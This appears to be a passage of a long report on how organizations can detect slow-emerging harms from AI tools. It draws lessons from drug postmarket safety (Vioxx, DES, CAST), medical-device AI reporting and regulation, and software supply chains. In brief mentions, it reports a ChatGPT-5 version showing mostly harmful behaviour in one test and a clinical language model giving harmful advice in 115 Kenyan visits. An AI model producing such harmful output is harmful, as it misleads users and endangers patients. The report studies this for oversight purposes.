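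A new version of an AI tool can behave quite differently from the old one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared versions of AI models that grade essays and found that all five updates changed how harshly the model graded. Some made it harsher and others more lenient, even within one company's models, so past updates were little help in predicting the next one's effect.

A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 run through OpenAI's API in August and October 2025. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, and in October the balance was roughly reversed. Different teams ran the two tests, but they got similar results for the older ChatGPT-4o, so a difference in method probably doesn't explain the reversal. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found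 a change even in a model that the vendor documents as a fixed snapshot. At the same low setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in none later.

Whether the observation period must start again after an update depends on how the harm comes about. If endoscopists lose skill because software does part of the search, they go on losing practice whichever version is installed, so time spent using earlier versions still counts. If the harm comes from errors in the model's output, a new version may remove one kind of error or introduce another, so months without harm under the old version are little evidence that the new one is safe. An organization should therefore record which version people used and when, and regularly repeat a fixed set of test cases to catch changes that the vendor has not announced.

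### Setting a window when nobody knows the latency

Usually nobody knows how long a new tool's harms will take to appear, but an organization can often estimate a rough range. Sometimes the harm depends on an event whose date is known. Errors in payroll code may not appear until the end of the tax year, and a vendor's price increase may not appear until the first contract renewal. If the concern is that trainees will never learn to work alone, the harm cannot fully show until the first group trained with the tool is expected to work alone.

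Similar harms can also provide a range. Nishiura and colleagues had too few deaths to measure the delay for swine flu, so they borrowed it from earlier influenza and then tried averages from 6 to 14 days, along with different amounts of variation. Their estimate of the American death rate moved between 0.81% and 4.48%, depending on the assumption. An organization can do the same for the 1,000 users who join over a year. If no harm appears, the upper limits are:

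| If the harm occurs between | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months 3 and 12 of use | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Months 6 and 24 of use | 3.6% | 0.45% | 0.3% |
| Months 12 and 36 of use | No limit | 1.2% | 0.4% |

An organization that considers all three ranges plausible and wants to rule out a harm to more than about 1% of users should plan to watch for a little over two years. A smaller organization may never be able to rule out such a harm alone. With 200 users, for example, the limit cannot fall below 1.5% however long they use the tool, so the organization would have to combine its records with those of others.

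The earliest users, whether in the same organization or elsewhere, are the best check on these assumptions. If some of them have suffered the harm, the timing of their cases shows whether new ones are becoming rare. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, developed a formal test of this for medical studies. They consider follow-up long enough when an event after the end of the study is very unlikely. Their test assumes that events do not become more frequent again later, so a second wave of harm could make its result wrong. If none of the earliest users has suffered the harm, there is no timing to study, and the organization has to judge from the mechanism and from similar harms.

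The organization should write down what it cannot learn from the window it chooses. After a year with the 1,000 users, it could accurately write: "We have probably ruled out a harm that affects more than 3.6% of users, if it occurs between months 6 and 24 of use and we would notice it at once. We have learned almost nothing about harms that take more than a year to appear, harms to people whose outcomes we do not follow, or the version of the model installed last month."

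## What has drug safety learned about harms that appear after approval?

Drug regulators have learned to expect some harms to appear after approval, because companies test new drugs on too few people, and for too short a time, to reveal rare or slow harms. They have also learned that a harm that began within months can go unnoticed until years after approval. In those cases, someone could have found it sooner by comparing the right groups or combining existing results.

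### Why trials miss late harm

Companies follow an international guideline when they test medicines meant for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. The agency still lists this version as current. The drafters believed that most side effects first occur within a few months but acknowledged that the evidence on timing was incomplete.

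If none of the 100 people treated for a year has a serious side effect, the true risk over that year could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. A year of observation would also miss any harm that begins later. The drafters did not expect companies to find harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

It is also hard to notice when a drug makes an already common illness more common. Suppose 100 people take a drug for a year, 500 for six months and 900 for three months, for a total of 575 *patient-years* of use. If the drug raises the rate of heart attacks and similar events from 0.78 to 1.50 per 100 patient-years, the company should expect about nine cases instead of four or five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A trial would need about 3,450 patient-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

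The guideline calls for more patients or longer treatment when there is a specific reason to worry, such as late harm in animals or from a related drug. Under the guideline, trials may also need more patients when the benefit is small or when researchers have measured it only through an early indicator. US and Japanese regulators want the one-year results before approval, while European regulators may accept them afterwards. Most of the main trials behind US approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common in FDA-approved drugs*.

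### Rofecoxib and the missing placebo group

Merck began selling the arthritis painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. It was meant to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reports the VIGOR trial, in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis were randomly assigned to rofecoxib or to naproxen, an older painkiller, and followed for a median of nine months. There were 2.1 ulcers, bleeds and similar events per 100 patient-years with rofecoxib and 4.5 with naproxen.

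Heart attacks, however, were more common with rofecoxib, affecting 0.4% of patients compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. Bombardier and colleagues presented this as a reduction with naproxen. Naproxen could have prevented some heart attacks, because it makes blood less likely to clot. But rofecoxib could equally have been causing them, and the trial had no placebo group to show how many would have occurred without either drug. The 1995 guideline had warned that a comparison with another active drug gives no direct measure of that background rate.

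The published figures also left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) reported in *Expression of Concern* that the full count was 20 heart attacks with rofecoxib and 4 with naproxen. The three journal editors had learned from a subpoenaed memo that at least two of the paper's authors knew about the missing cases four and a half months before publication.

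The omission made the risk look easier to avoid. The original paper found no significant difference in heart attacks between rofecoxib and naproxen among patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin. With the missing cases included, 12 of these patients had heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, although that difference could still have been due to chance.

On the full count, rofecoxib users had about three extra heart attacks for every four serious digestive events they avoided, compared with naproxen users. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the drug's label changed in 2002 to highlight the possible heart risk. Merck still kept selling the drug.

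### The claim that the first 18 months were safe

The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial Merck was running for a different purpose. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, tested whether three years of rofecoxib would prevent adenomas, a type of bowel growth. They gave 1,287 people rofecoxib and 1,299 a placebo. An outside safety board and the trial's steering committee recommended stopping on September 30, 2004, two months before the planned end, and Merck withdrew the drug that day. By then an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

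| Confirmed heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events | Rofecoxib | Placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months 0–18 | 22 (1.33 per 100 patient-years) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64–2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77–13.32) |
| Whole trial | 46 (1.50) | 26 (0.78) | 1.92 (1.19–3.11) |

Bresalier and colleagues concluded that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months. This conclusion mattered to people who had taken the drug for less time and to Merck, which faced more than 11,500 lawsuits by mid-2006.

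The figures never supported the claim well. The confidence interval for the first 18 months includes 1.92, the relative risk for the whole trial, so the early results are compatible with the same near-doubling of risk. The relative risk rose in the second half mainly because the placebo group's rate fell by two-thirds, while the rate with rofecoxib rose by only about 30%.

The formal evidence that the relative risk changed over time was a statistical test that the researchers had run incorrectly. They had planned to use the logarithm of time but used time itself. The planned test gave a *p*-value of 0.07, which is not significant by the usual standard, instead of 0.01. The journal withdrew the statements that referred to 18 months. Errors and Omissions' *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (2006) quotes the journal's correction.

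CBS News' *Revised Study Reveals Vioxx Flaw* reported that the correction revealed a raised risk throughout treatment. This overstated the finding, because failing to show that risk changed over time does not prove that it was constant. The journal's statistical consultant wrote more cautiously that nobody could conclude from the data that a shorter course was safe, according to Physician's First Watch (2006). Merck still maintained that the risk rose only after 18 months.

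Some of the harm may also have gone uncounted because many people stopped taking their tablets early. By the time the trial ended, 32% of the rofecoxib group and 25% of the placebo group had done so, most often because of a medical problem. The researchers counted events only until 14 days after the last dose, so if someone stopped because of high blood pressure and had a heart attack a month later, the heart attack was not counted. When researchers included such later events, a difference between the groups seemed to emerge after about four months, HealthDay reported, although there were too few cases to be sure.

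The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), covered at least a year after treatment for most participants. It used a slightly different set of events, which occurred in 59 people in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group. The relative risk did not change substantially over time. The results were consistent with a risk that rose early and stayed elevated for a year after people stopped taking the drug.

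### Late harm and late recognition

Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, examined whether the drug's danger could have been recognized before 2004. They used a *cumulative meta-analysis*, adding the results of 18 randomized trials in the order the data became available and recalculating the combined result each time. By the end of 2000, there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk with rofecoxib was 2.3 times that in the comparison groups (95% interval 1.22–4.33). They found little evidence that the relative risk depended on trial length, and concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

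They also tested whether a protective effect of naproxen could explain the VIGOR result. In 11 observational studies, naproxen users had about 14% fewer heart attacks than others. If naproxen caused that whole difference, the VIGOR naproxen group would have had about five heart attacks without it instead of four, still far fewer than the 20 in the rofecoxib group.

But much of this evidence came from VIGOR. In trials that compared rofecoxib with a placebo, the relative risk was 1.04, with an interval from 0.34 to 3.12, a range that includes both a large benefit and a large harm. A later study pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials and found that, by June 2001, deaths and clotting events were 35% more common with rofecoxib, a result of borderline statistical significance. All its authors had consulted for people suing Merck, and the company called their methods flawed, according to MDedge.

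At the end of 2000, the evidence was probably too weak to prove that rofecoxib caused heart attacks, but it was strong enough to cast doubt on the naproxen explanation and justify a large trial to settle the question. Instead, the answer came almost four years later from a trial about bowel growths. In the terms used for the housing office, the latency was probably a few months, and most of the delay was detection lag.

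From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, doctors in Boston reported on eight young women with a type of vaginal cancer that is very rare at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES during pregnancy, compared with none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group. The FDA advised against using DES in pregnancy that year.

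DES had a latency of roughly two decades but a short detection lag. Nobody could have seen the cancers much earlier, and even a twenty-year study of the women who took the drug would have missed them unless it also followed their children. Eight cases were enough to detect the harm because the cancer was so rare. Rofecoxib caused far more heart attacks than DES caused cancers, but heart attacks are so common that a doctor whose 65-year-old patient has one has no particular reason to suspect a painkiller.

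### When an early indicator improves and patients die

An early indicator can shorten the wait, but it can also fail badly, as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed in 1989. People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors had been prescribing drugs that suppress those beats. The trial enrolled people in whom the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, then randomly assigned them to continue with a drug or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 people taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

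The irregular beats did predict death, and the drugs did reduce them, but the drugs also affected the heart in ways the indicator did not measure. Relying on an indicator therefore requires evidence that improving it *by this particular means* also improves the outcome. The same would apply to an office that judged its AI tool by how many files caseworkers open. Doctors could not have learned of the harm from their own patients, because deaths after a heart attack are common and a doctor who sees the irregular beats disappear will naturally credit the drug when patients survive.

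### How often do safety problems emerge after approval?

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 (32%) had at least one safety event. For those 71, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

An "event" here is an action by the FDA or the manufacturer, and does not necessarily mean that the drug was too dangerous to use. The events were 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 additions to boxed warnings (the most prominent warnings on a US drug label) and 59 safety communications, which alert doctors or the public to a risk. The 4.2 years therefore include latency, detection lag and the time the FDA took to respond. They are also not a safe waiting period, since half of the first events came later and a quarter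 came after six years.

The number of events also depends on how actively a regulator looks and warns. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* compared how four European countries handled the same 185 medicines. The French regulator issued at least one safety communication for 50 of them, and the Spanish regulator for 21. A country with few warnings may have fewer problems or may be reporting less. Joseph Ross, who worked on the American study, told MDedge that the FDA's communications showed it was following new drugs well.

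More recent figures are somewhat lower. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) found such actions for 130 of 560 medicines (23%) approved from 2001 to 2019, though problems have had much less time to emerge for some of them. They mainly studied a 2007 law that gave the FDA stronger powers to monitor drugs and demand studies. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years before the law to 1.8 years after it. Across all the drugs, however, they found no clear difference in timing, so the law may have had little effect on how soon problems are discovered.

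Drugs can also stay on the market for years after a harm is first reported. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* looked only at drugs that at least one country eventually withdrew. For those launched after 1960, the median time from launch was 4 years to the first report of an adverse reaction and 10 years to the first withdrawal. Some of the delay may have gone into checking whether the drugs had caused the reactions in a few early reports, but patients kept taking them in the meantime.

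### Reports from doctors and patients

The oldest method of finding late harm is *spontaneous reporting*, in which doctors, patients and companies tell a regulator when they suspect that a drug has caused a problem. Regulators usually don't know how many people took the drug or how many cases went unreported, so they cannot calculate a risk from the reports alone. They can ask whether a problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) measures this. Here is an invented example:

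| | Reports of liver failure | Other reports | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New drug | *a* = 10 | *b* = 190 | 200 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 1,000 | *d* = 99,000 | 100,000 |

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Liver failure makes up 5% of reports about the new drug and 1% of reports about other drugs, so the ratio is 5. A common rule is to investigate further when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

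The ratio depends on which harms people report, so a ratio of 5 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure five times as likely. Suppose a newspaper story about rashes prompts 300 more reports of rashes from the new drug. Liver failure now makes up 10 of 500 reports instead of 10 of 200, and the ratio falls from 5 to 2 although the drug is as dangerous as before. A story about liver failure could raise the ratio in the same way.

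Spontaneous reporting is good at catching rare, striking problems that occur soon after someone takes a drug, but poor at catching an increase in a common illness, because few people report a heart attack they have no reason to blame on a drug. Late harms are hard to catch for the same reason. A doctor treating a young woman for cancer in 1970 would have had to ask what her mother took before she was born to link the cancer to a drug.

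### Searching health records

In *active surveillance*, researchers look for harm in existing records instead of waiting for someone to suspect it. The 2007 law required the FDA to build such a system, now called Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own patient records but put them into a common format. When the FDA has a question, each organization runs the same program on its own data and returns mostly summary results.

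These records show how many people took a drug, so researchers can compare the rate of heart attacks among its users with the rate among users of another drug. They also contain far more people than a trial. If the risk rises as soon as people start the drug, 100,000 users would need only about two weeks to accumulate the 3,450 patient-years required to detect an effect like rofecoxib's.

Patients in ordinary care do not receive drugs at random. Doctors may give a new painkiller to people who are already in poorer health, and insurance records often leave out smoking and medicines bought without a prescription. A larger database does not remove these differences between patients. Observational studies of rofecoxib produced conflicting results for years. Among those that Bresalier and colleagues list, one found no increase in heart attacks among new users, another found an increase only at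 high doses, and a third found an increase in the first 90 days of use but not afterwards.

Records are also less useful for finding harms that take many years to appear. Americans often change insurers, which may split a person's history between unconnected databases. A system could have found the harm from DES only by linking women's prescriptions to their daughters' diagnoses twenty years later.

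### Studies that companies must do after approval

Regulators can also approve a drug on condition that the company continues to study it. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that 97 of the 110 new medicines the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012 (88%) came with at least one required study. More than half came with a study that the company had voluntarily agreed to do. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* explains that these studies matter more for drugs approved through faster routes, which often rely on fewer and shorter trials.

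A required study can answer a specific question that neither reports nor records can settle, especially if it assigns patients at random. The main weakness is that companies have less reason to hurry once they can sell the drug. For medicines approved in 2009 and 2010, companies had completed about half of the required studies after five or six years and had not started about a fifth.

A finished study may not reveal much either. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviewed 24 studies that Korea required companies to run. Many ended with conclusions such as "well tolerated", but none had a comparison group. In one, 40% of patients had a medical problem during the study. Without similar patients who did not take the drug to compare with, nobody can tell how many of those problems the drug caused.

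### Restricted and conditional approval

When a drug could have a large benefit, a regulator can let some patients take it before the evidence is complete. Under the FDA's *accelerated approval*, a company can start selling a drug for a serious illness because it improves an early indicator, such as the size of a tumour. The company must then usually confirm that patients live longer or feel better, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if they do not. The European Union has a similar *conditional* authorization, which the company must renew every year.

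Follow-up after accelerated approval mainly checks whether the drug works. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later converted 33 to ordinary approval, and 8 were still pending. The other 11 left the market, only two of them for safety reasons.

The study also found that 69% of these drugs had a later safety action, but it counted every new warning on a drug's label, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 32% in Downing and colleagues' study. By their narrower measure, which includes only boxed warnings, safety communications and safety withdrawals, the share is at most 12 of 52, or 23%. In a fairer comparison, Downing and colleagues found that safety events were about twice as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval as for others. Drugs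 that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events than the rest, so quick review does not seem to be the cause. The thinner evidence behind accelerated approval may explain the difference, although these drugs also treat more serious illnesses and may receive closer attention.

A regulator can also limit who receives a drug and how. Thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects around 1960, is now a cancer treatment, and American patients who could become pregnant must have regular pregnancy tests to get it. Such a programme works well when the harm is already understood. Restrictions don't help anyone detect an unknown harm sooner, and they may delay detection because fewer people take the drug. But they limit how many people are exposed in the meantime, which would have been the only real protection for the daughters of women who took DES.

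## How much of the drug-safety system exists for AI tools?

Only parts of the drug-safety system exist for AI tools, and nearly all of them cover AI used in medicine. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report some failures of AI medical devices, and the FDA has begun funding a system to monitor these devices in use. Usually no regulator collects reports of harm from the AI that offices buy to draft letters or write code. Most existing duties also apply only after an incident, but staff can lose a skill, or an organization can become dependent on a vendor, without any incident to report.

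### Proposals for reporting harm from AI

In 2021, Embi proposed the term *algorithmovigilance* for monitoring medical algorithms the way pharmacovigilance monitors drugs. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, turned the idea into a list of practices. They want developers to keep testing an AI system after approval, at different hospitals and times, and to publish regular updates on its safety. They also want hospitals to describe data and models in the same terms, so that hospitals with the same problem can recognize that they share it. Each system would come with a document like a drug leaflet, listing its known harms and how often they occur.

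Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, published in 2025, propose a reporting system for AI in general, based on those for drugs, aviation and cybersecurity. The two proposals differ in who would report what:

| | Balendran and colleagues | Gailmard and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to report | Suspected harmful effects of AI in healthcare | Severe, narrowly defined events at first; lesser harms voluntarily |
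| Who reports | Anyone in contact with the system, including patients, staff and developers | Main AI developers by law; other companies and users if they wish |
| Where reports go | Public software-tracking sites, or private databases for sensitive data | Existing agencies where possible, such as the FDA for medical devices |

Gailmard and colleagues want to start narrowly because too many minor reports could make the serious ones easy to miss. But reporting of slow harms would then depend mostly on volunteers, who may have good reason to stay quiet, since a hospital that reports fading skills is admitting its own weakness. Aviation partly addresses this problem by letting pilots report safety problems to a system run by NASA. Reporting gives them some protection from lawsuits and from losing their licence.

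### What the rules require in late 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general monitoring system. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The organization using the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If a serious incident occurs, the organization must tell the provider and the authorities, and the provider must normally report it within 15 days. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

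The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and education, and the later one to AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. An employer that starts screening applicants with AI in December 2026 will have done so for a year before the duties begin.

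Some American states require the companies that develop the most powerful AI models to report incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes a 15-day deadline in California, already in force, and a 72-hour deadline in New York from January 2027. These laws cover critical safety incidents, so an employer is unlikely to learn much from them about how a year of ordinary use affects its staff.

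The FDA's older reporting rules for medical devices also apply to devices that use AI. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals and importers also have reporting duties.

The FDA is still deciding what else to require of AI devices, and two consultations have created no new duties. In September 2025 it invited comments on how to measure the devices' performance in real use. Mondaq's *FDA seeks input on real world performance of AI enabled medical devices* lists human-AI interaction and triggers for reassessment among the topics. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that again asked about monitoring after approval. The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*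 from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* reports that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

In December 2026, ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that works on patient safety, announced an FDA contract to monitor AI devices in real use. Participating hospitals will supply 12 months of data, and ECRI will test some devices in its own laboratory and post results on a public website (康, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*, 2026). ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI, which have begun to arrive (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

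The hospital data could reveal problems that nobody has reported. The twelve months of data could also begin after a device's first year of use. A hospital that installed a device two years ago could provide evidence about the third year, though it may have no good record of how its staff performed before the device arrived. The hospitals that volunteer may be the ones that already manage AI most carefully.

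### What the reports on medical AI have found

The FDA keeps reports of device problems in a public database called MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched it for reports on 823 AI devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. Of these, 857 described malfunctions, 84 injuries and 2 deaths. Neither death appeared to be related to the device. In one case, a husband told the manufacturer that his wife, who used its blood glucose meter, had died after many health problems.

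That glucose meter and a system that identifies microbes accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. They may have more users than other AI devices, or their manufacturers may report more carefully, so the counts don't show that they are the most dangerous. Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from MAUDE because it does not record how often people use each device.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of problems for only 36 of 691 devices. Some of the others may be safe, but people often fail to report problems with medical devices of any kind. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* found that about 45% of health professionals had encountered harm or a problem involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from partly different groups of surveys, which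 varied widely, but they suggest that many problems never reach a regulator.

The reports that are filed often lack information needed to study delayed harm. The date of the event was missing from 32% of reports on AI devices, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. Without that date, nobody can calculate the latency or the detection lag. The location of the event was missing from all of the AI reports, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%.

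The reports can also give the wrong cause. In one case, a heart scan analysis found no problem, but the patient later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The case was reported as an injury involving an AI device, but the manufacturer found that a human analyst had made the mistake. A hospital would still want to know how often the whole service gives patients wrong results, whether the error comes from the AI or a person.

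Recalls provide another measure, since each one means a manufacturer or regulator has decided that a problem needs correcting. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices until August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled. The median time from approval to recall was 458 days (about 15 months). The true delay is probably longer, because many devices had not been on the market long enough for the study to capture late recalls. The FDA's list has since grown to more than 1,600 AI devices, so over 40% of those now available were not in the study.

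Ren and colleagues also looked for warnings about each device in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found none for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Manufacturers may have discovered some of these faults themselves, which would be a good sign. The researchers may also have missed some reports, because they had to match them by device and company name. Still, a hospital relying on these two sources would have had no warning for about half of the recalled devices.

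Evidence from before approval only weakly predicted later recalls. Manufacturers had reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, of which 2.6% were recalled, compared with 7.8% of the 218 devices without one. The gap was much smaller after the researchers adjusted for other device features. For a typical device with no safety warnings, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a study and 4.9% without one, but both estimates were very uncertain.

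Clinical performance studies often don't show whether patients benefit. Of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026). For most medical AI, questions that a drug trial would have settled earlier have to be settled by monitoring after approval.

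Researchers can learn more by examining a defined set of cases than by waiting for reports. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) describes a review of 1,469 patient visits at Kenyan clinics where a language model advised clinicians. Reviewers found actively harmful advice in 115 visits, and in 67 of those it reached the final medical record. They also judged that the model had fully removed an existing risk in 118 visits. A reporting system would probably have missed most of the harmful advice and nearly all of the benefit.

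A later trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya found no significant difference in how many treatments had failed after 14 days. This is reassuring about the immediate effect on patients, but it cannot show whether clinicians who use the model for two years will still notice its mistakes.

### Harm without an incident

The Polish colonoscopy study shows how incident reporting could miss a loss of skill completely. If the whole fall in unassisted detection was due to lost skill, which is far from certain, that loss led doctors to miss growths in about 39 patients, all during procedures done without the AI. No device malfunctioned, and no patient or doctor would have known that anything had gone wrong. Even if one of these patients developed cancer years later, nobody would have much reason to file a report about software that had not been running.

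The definitions of a reportable event therefore matter as much as people's willingness to report. The FDA's rules cover deaths, injuries and malfunctions, and the EU's cover "serious incidents" of similar severity. Gailmard and colleagues see an advantage in having "a realized event" trigger a report, because companies then have less freedom to decide which risks to disclose. That argument is a good one when failures are sudden, but a gradual loss of skill may produce no event until the tool breaks down and people find that they cannot manage without it.

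Babic and colleagues point out that some errors in the AI itself also can't be seen in any single case. Suppose a device tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, and 30 of them turn out to have it. The device's estimate is clearly wrong for the group, but no single healthy patient proves it wrong, because someone with an 80% chance of a disease can still be healthy. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA updates every three months on changes to a device's training data and conditions of use, and on whether it gives similar patients similar results.

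Regular monitoring can find this kind of problem. Sebin and Sebin cite a prediction model used across the US Veterans Health Administration. Researchers who tracked its results found that its alarms had become less reliable over time. The EU's requirement to collect performance data throughout a system's life could reveal similar declines, so the law does more than react to incidents.

Regular monitoring will miss people's loss of skills if it measures only how well the AI performs, or how well people perform with it. The EU's rules on monitoring high-risk systems do not specifically require anyone to compare people's unassisted performance before and after they start using a tool. The FDA has asked about human-AI interaction, which could lead to such a comparison, but it has not yet required one.

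A monitoring system could treat a gradual loss as a reportable event by setting a threshold in advance. For example, hospitals could agree to report any fall of six percentage points in unassisted adenoma detection. A single hospital would often have too few procedures to apply this rule reliably, but a network could combine its records and notice the fall much sooner. This is probably the best reason to build an outside system for skill loss instead of leaving each organization to monitor its own staff.

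It's harder to see who would collect evidence on growing dependence. A company that can't change vendors without rebuilding half its processes has a serious problem, but it hasn't suffered an injury or a malfunction. Sebin and Sebin list deskilling and vendor dependence among the long-term effects that "remain poorly quantified". The company may discover its dependence only when the vendor raises the price, and it may then prefer not to reveal its weak bargaining position.

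### Where an AI tool is unlike a drug

A drug usually stays the same after approval, while an AI tool may change many times. Sebin and Sebin cite a finding that 44.9% of the radiology AI devices studied had received software updates. A report about an AI tool is therefore of limited use unless it identifies the version that was running. Drug reports already include a batch number for a similar reason, and Balendran and colleagues want AI reports to include the version. Regulators can cope with planned changes, such as the regular adjustment of flu vaccines to match new strains, but they would find it much harder if a manufacturer could change a vaccine overnight without telling the doctors who give it.

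An AI tool has no fixed dose, and hours of use don't fully measure exposure. Two analysts may each use the same assistant for an hour a day, one to check her finished work and the other to do the work for her. The second would lose far more practice. Drug reports record the dose and the dates of treatment. Balendran and colleagues' list for AI reports includes details of the software, the work environment and the events before an error, but not how long the person had used the tool or how much of the task it did. Adding those two details would make the reports much more useful for studying delayed harm.

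Other medical devices have this problem too, because the result of an operation depends on the surgeon as well as the instrument. AI tools may have an advantage, since software can record every use, whereas a drug company rarely knows whether a patient swallowed the tablets. But the vendor usually holds those records, and they may include what the tool produced but not how carefully anyone checked it.

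Outsiders often don't know how many people use an AI tool. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that MAUDE has the same weakness for ordinary devices, and reports of suspected vaccine injuries also lack a reliable count of everyone vaccinated. The United States also has the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses medical records to compare vaccinated people with others. Hospitals could make similar comparisons for AI if their records showed which patients' care had involved it. A law firm or a housing office would have no comparable shared records.

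Doctors usually test whether a drug caused a side effect by stopping the drug and seeing whether the problem goes away. This test can also mislead when the harm is a lost skill, because the loss first becomes visible when a hospital stops using the AI tool and may seem to have started then. Balendran and colleagues suggest recreating the conditions of an error and removing parts of the AI system one at a time to find the cause. That should work well when the software makes a wrong diagnosis, but it doesn't test whether the doctor could have made the right one alone.

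Finally, the harm may be to an organization rather than to any one person, as when a hospital stops training new doctors to work without AI. Vaccine and device monitoring helps less here because it mostly detects harm to individuals. Antibiotic resistance is a closer comparison, because each prescription may help the patient who receives it, while heavy use gradually makes the drug less effective for everyone. Few doctors could trace a resistant infection to other people's prescriptions, so health agencies track resistance by regularly testing bacteria from patients. A profession worried about losing its skills could likewise test a sample of its members without AI every year, including newly qualified ones.

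## What do software supply chains show about waiting before adopting?

Waiting a few days before installing a new release of popular software avoids most fast attacks, because other people usually discover them within hours. It offers almost no protection against flaws that take years to find. Software is a useful comparison for AI tools because researchers can often tell when a problem began and when it was discovered.

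### How a bad release spreads within minutes

Most programs contain code that strangers wrote. A *dependency* is a package of such code that a program needs to work, such as one that reads dates or colours text. Developers publish packages in public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Packages have dependencies of their own, so an application may contain hundreds that its developers never chose. In a *supply-chain attack*, an attacker takes over one package and can then reach everyone who relies on it.

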